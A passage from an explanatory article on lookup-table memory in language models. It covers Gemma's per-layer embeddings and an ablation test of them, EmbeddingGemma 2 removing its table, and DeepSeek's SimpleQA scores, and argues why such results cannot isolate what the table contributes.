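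The team chose layer 2 partly because, as with Engram, the computer can fetch the rows while the first layer is still running.

### Google's tables serve more than facts

Unlike Engram, Gemma's tables, which Google calls per-layer embeddings, hold one vector for each token at each layer, and the model retrieves the same vector wherever the token appears. The tables can store something about the token "Wales", but they have no separate row for "Princess of Wales". The vectors are also short. *STEM* (2026) notes that in one version of Gemma 3n they have 256 numbers, while the model's feed-forward layers expand to 16,384.

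*Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026) reports a test on a model with these tables. The researchers replaced each token's vector with the average for its layer, which removed everything specific to the token. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 92.9 to 43.5 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, it fell from 56.9 to 23.0 per cent, about the level of guessing.

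Word problems supply their own facts, so the model must use the table for more than factual recall. As in other removal tests, some of the damage probably occurred because the model was never trained to run without the table. Even so, the result differs from Engram's, where the model kept most of its reading comprehension with the table switched off. A lookup table can store information separately and still hold more than the knowledge a developer might want to edit or audit.

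Google has also found a use where the table does not help. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that converts text, images and video into vectors for tasks such as search. Google removed the table from this model and kept only a calculation based on the ordinary token vectors. This saved memory and slightly improved results, by 0.69 points on video and 0.61 on visual documents. The table gave the model no direct information about images and video because they have no text tokens to look up.

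### Why field results don't isolate the memory

DeepSeek's own scores show how hard it is to credit a table with anything in a finished product. The company compared V4.1-Flash with two earlier models before any of them had learned to act as assistants. On SimpleQA Verified, the results followed size:

| Model | Total parameters, including any table | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 30.1 |
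| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 55.2 |

If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling in size, the two older models' scores imply about 40 per cent for a model the size of V4.1-Flash's backbone and 44 per cent for one the size of its backbone and table together. V4.1-Flash's actual score falls between the two. Three models can't establish a trend, but these scores give no sign that a table stores obscure facts better than the same number of ordinary parameters would. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the model's world knowledge comparable to V4-Pro's, which is true of broad exams such as MMLU-Pro (74.1 against 73.5) but not of obscure facts.

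V4.1-Flash also differs from V4-Flash in its attention, the arrangement of its layers and its training data, which now include images. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better data. Differences between search products are also hard to attribute to one cause, because the model, the search engine, the instructions and often the questions all change together. Even switching between the two modes of DeepSeek's chatbot changes the kind of search and the amount of reasoning.

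A cleaner test would train two models on the same text, one with an outside store from the start and one without. Both would answer the same questions with and without the same search engine, and the researchers would count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. No such comparison has been found so far for a deployed system. The closest is Feldman and colleagues' test of Co-LMLM and an ordinary model with and without retrieved documents, but those models are about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.
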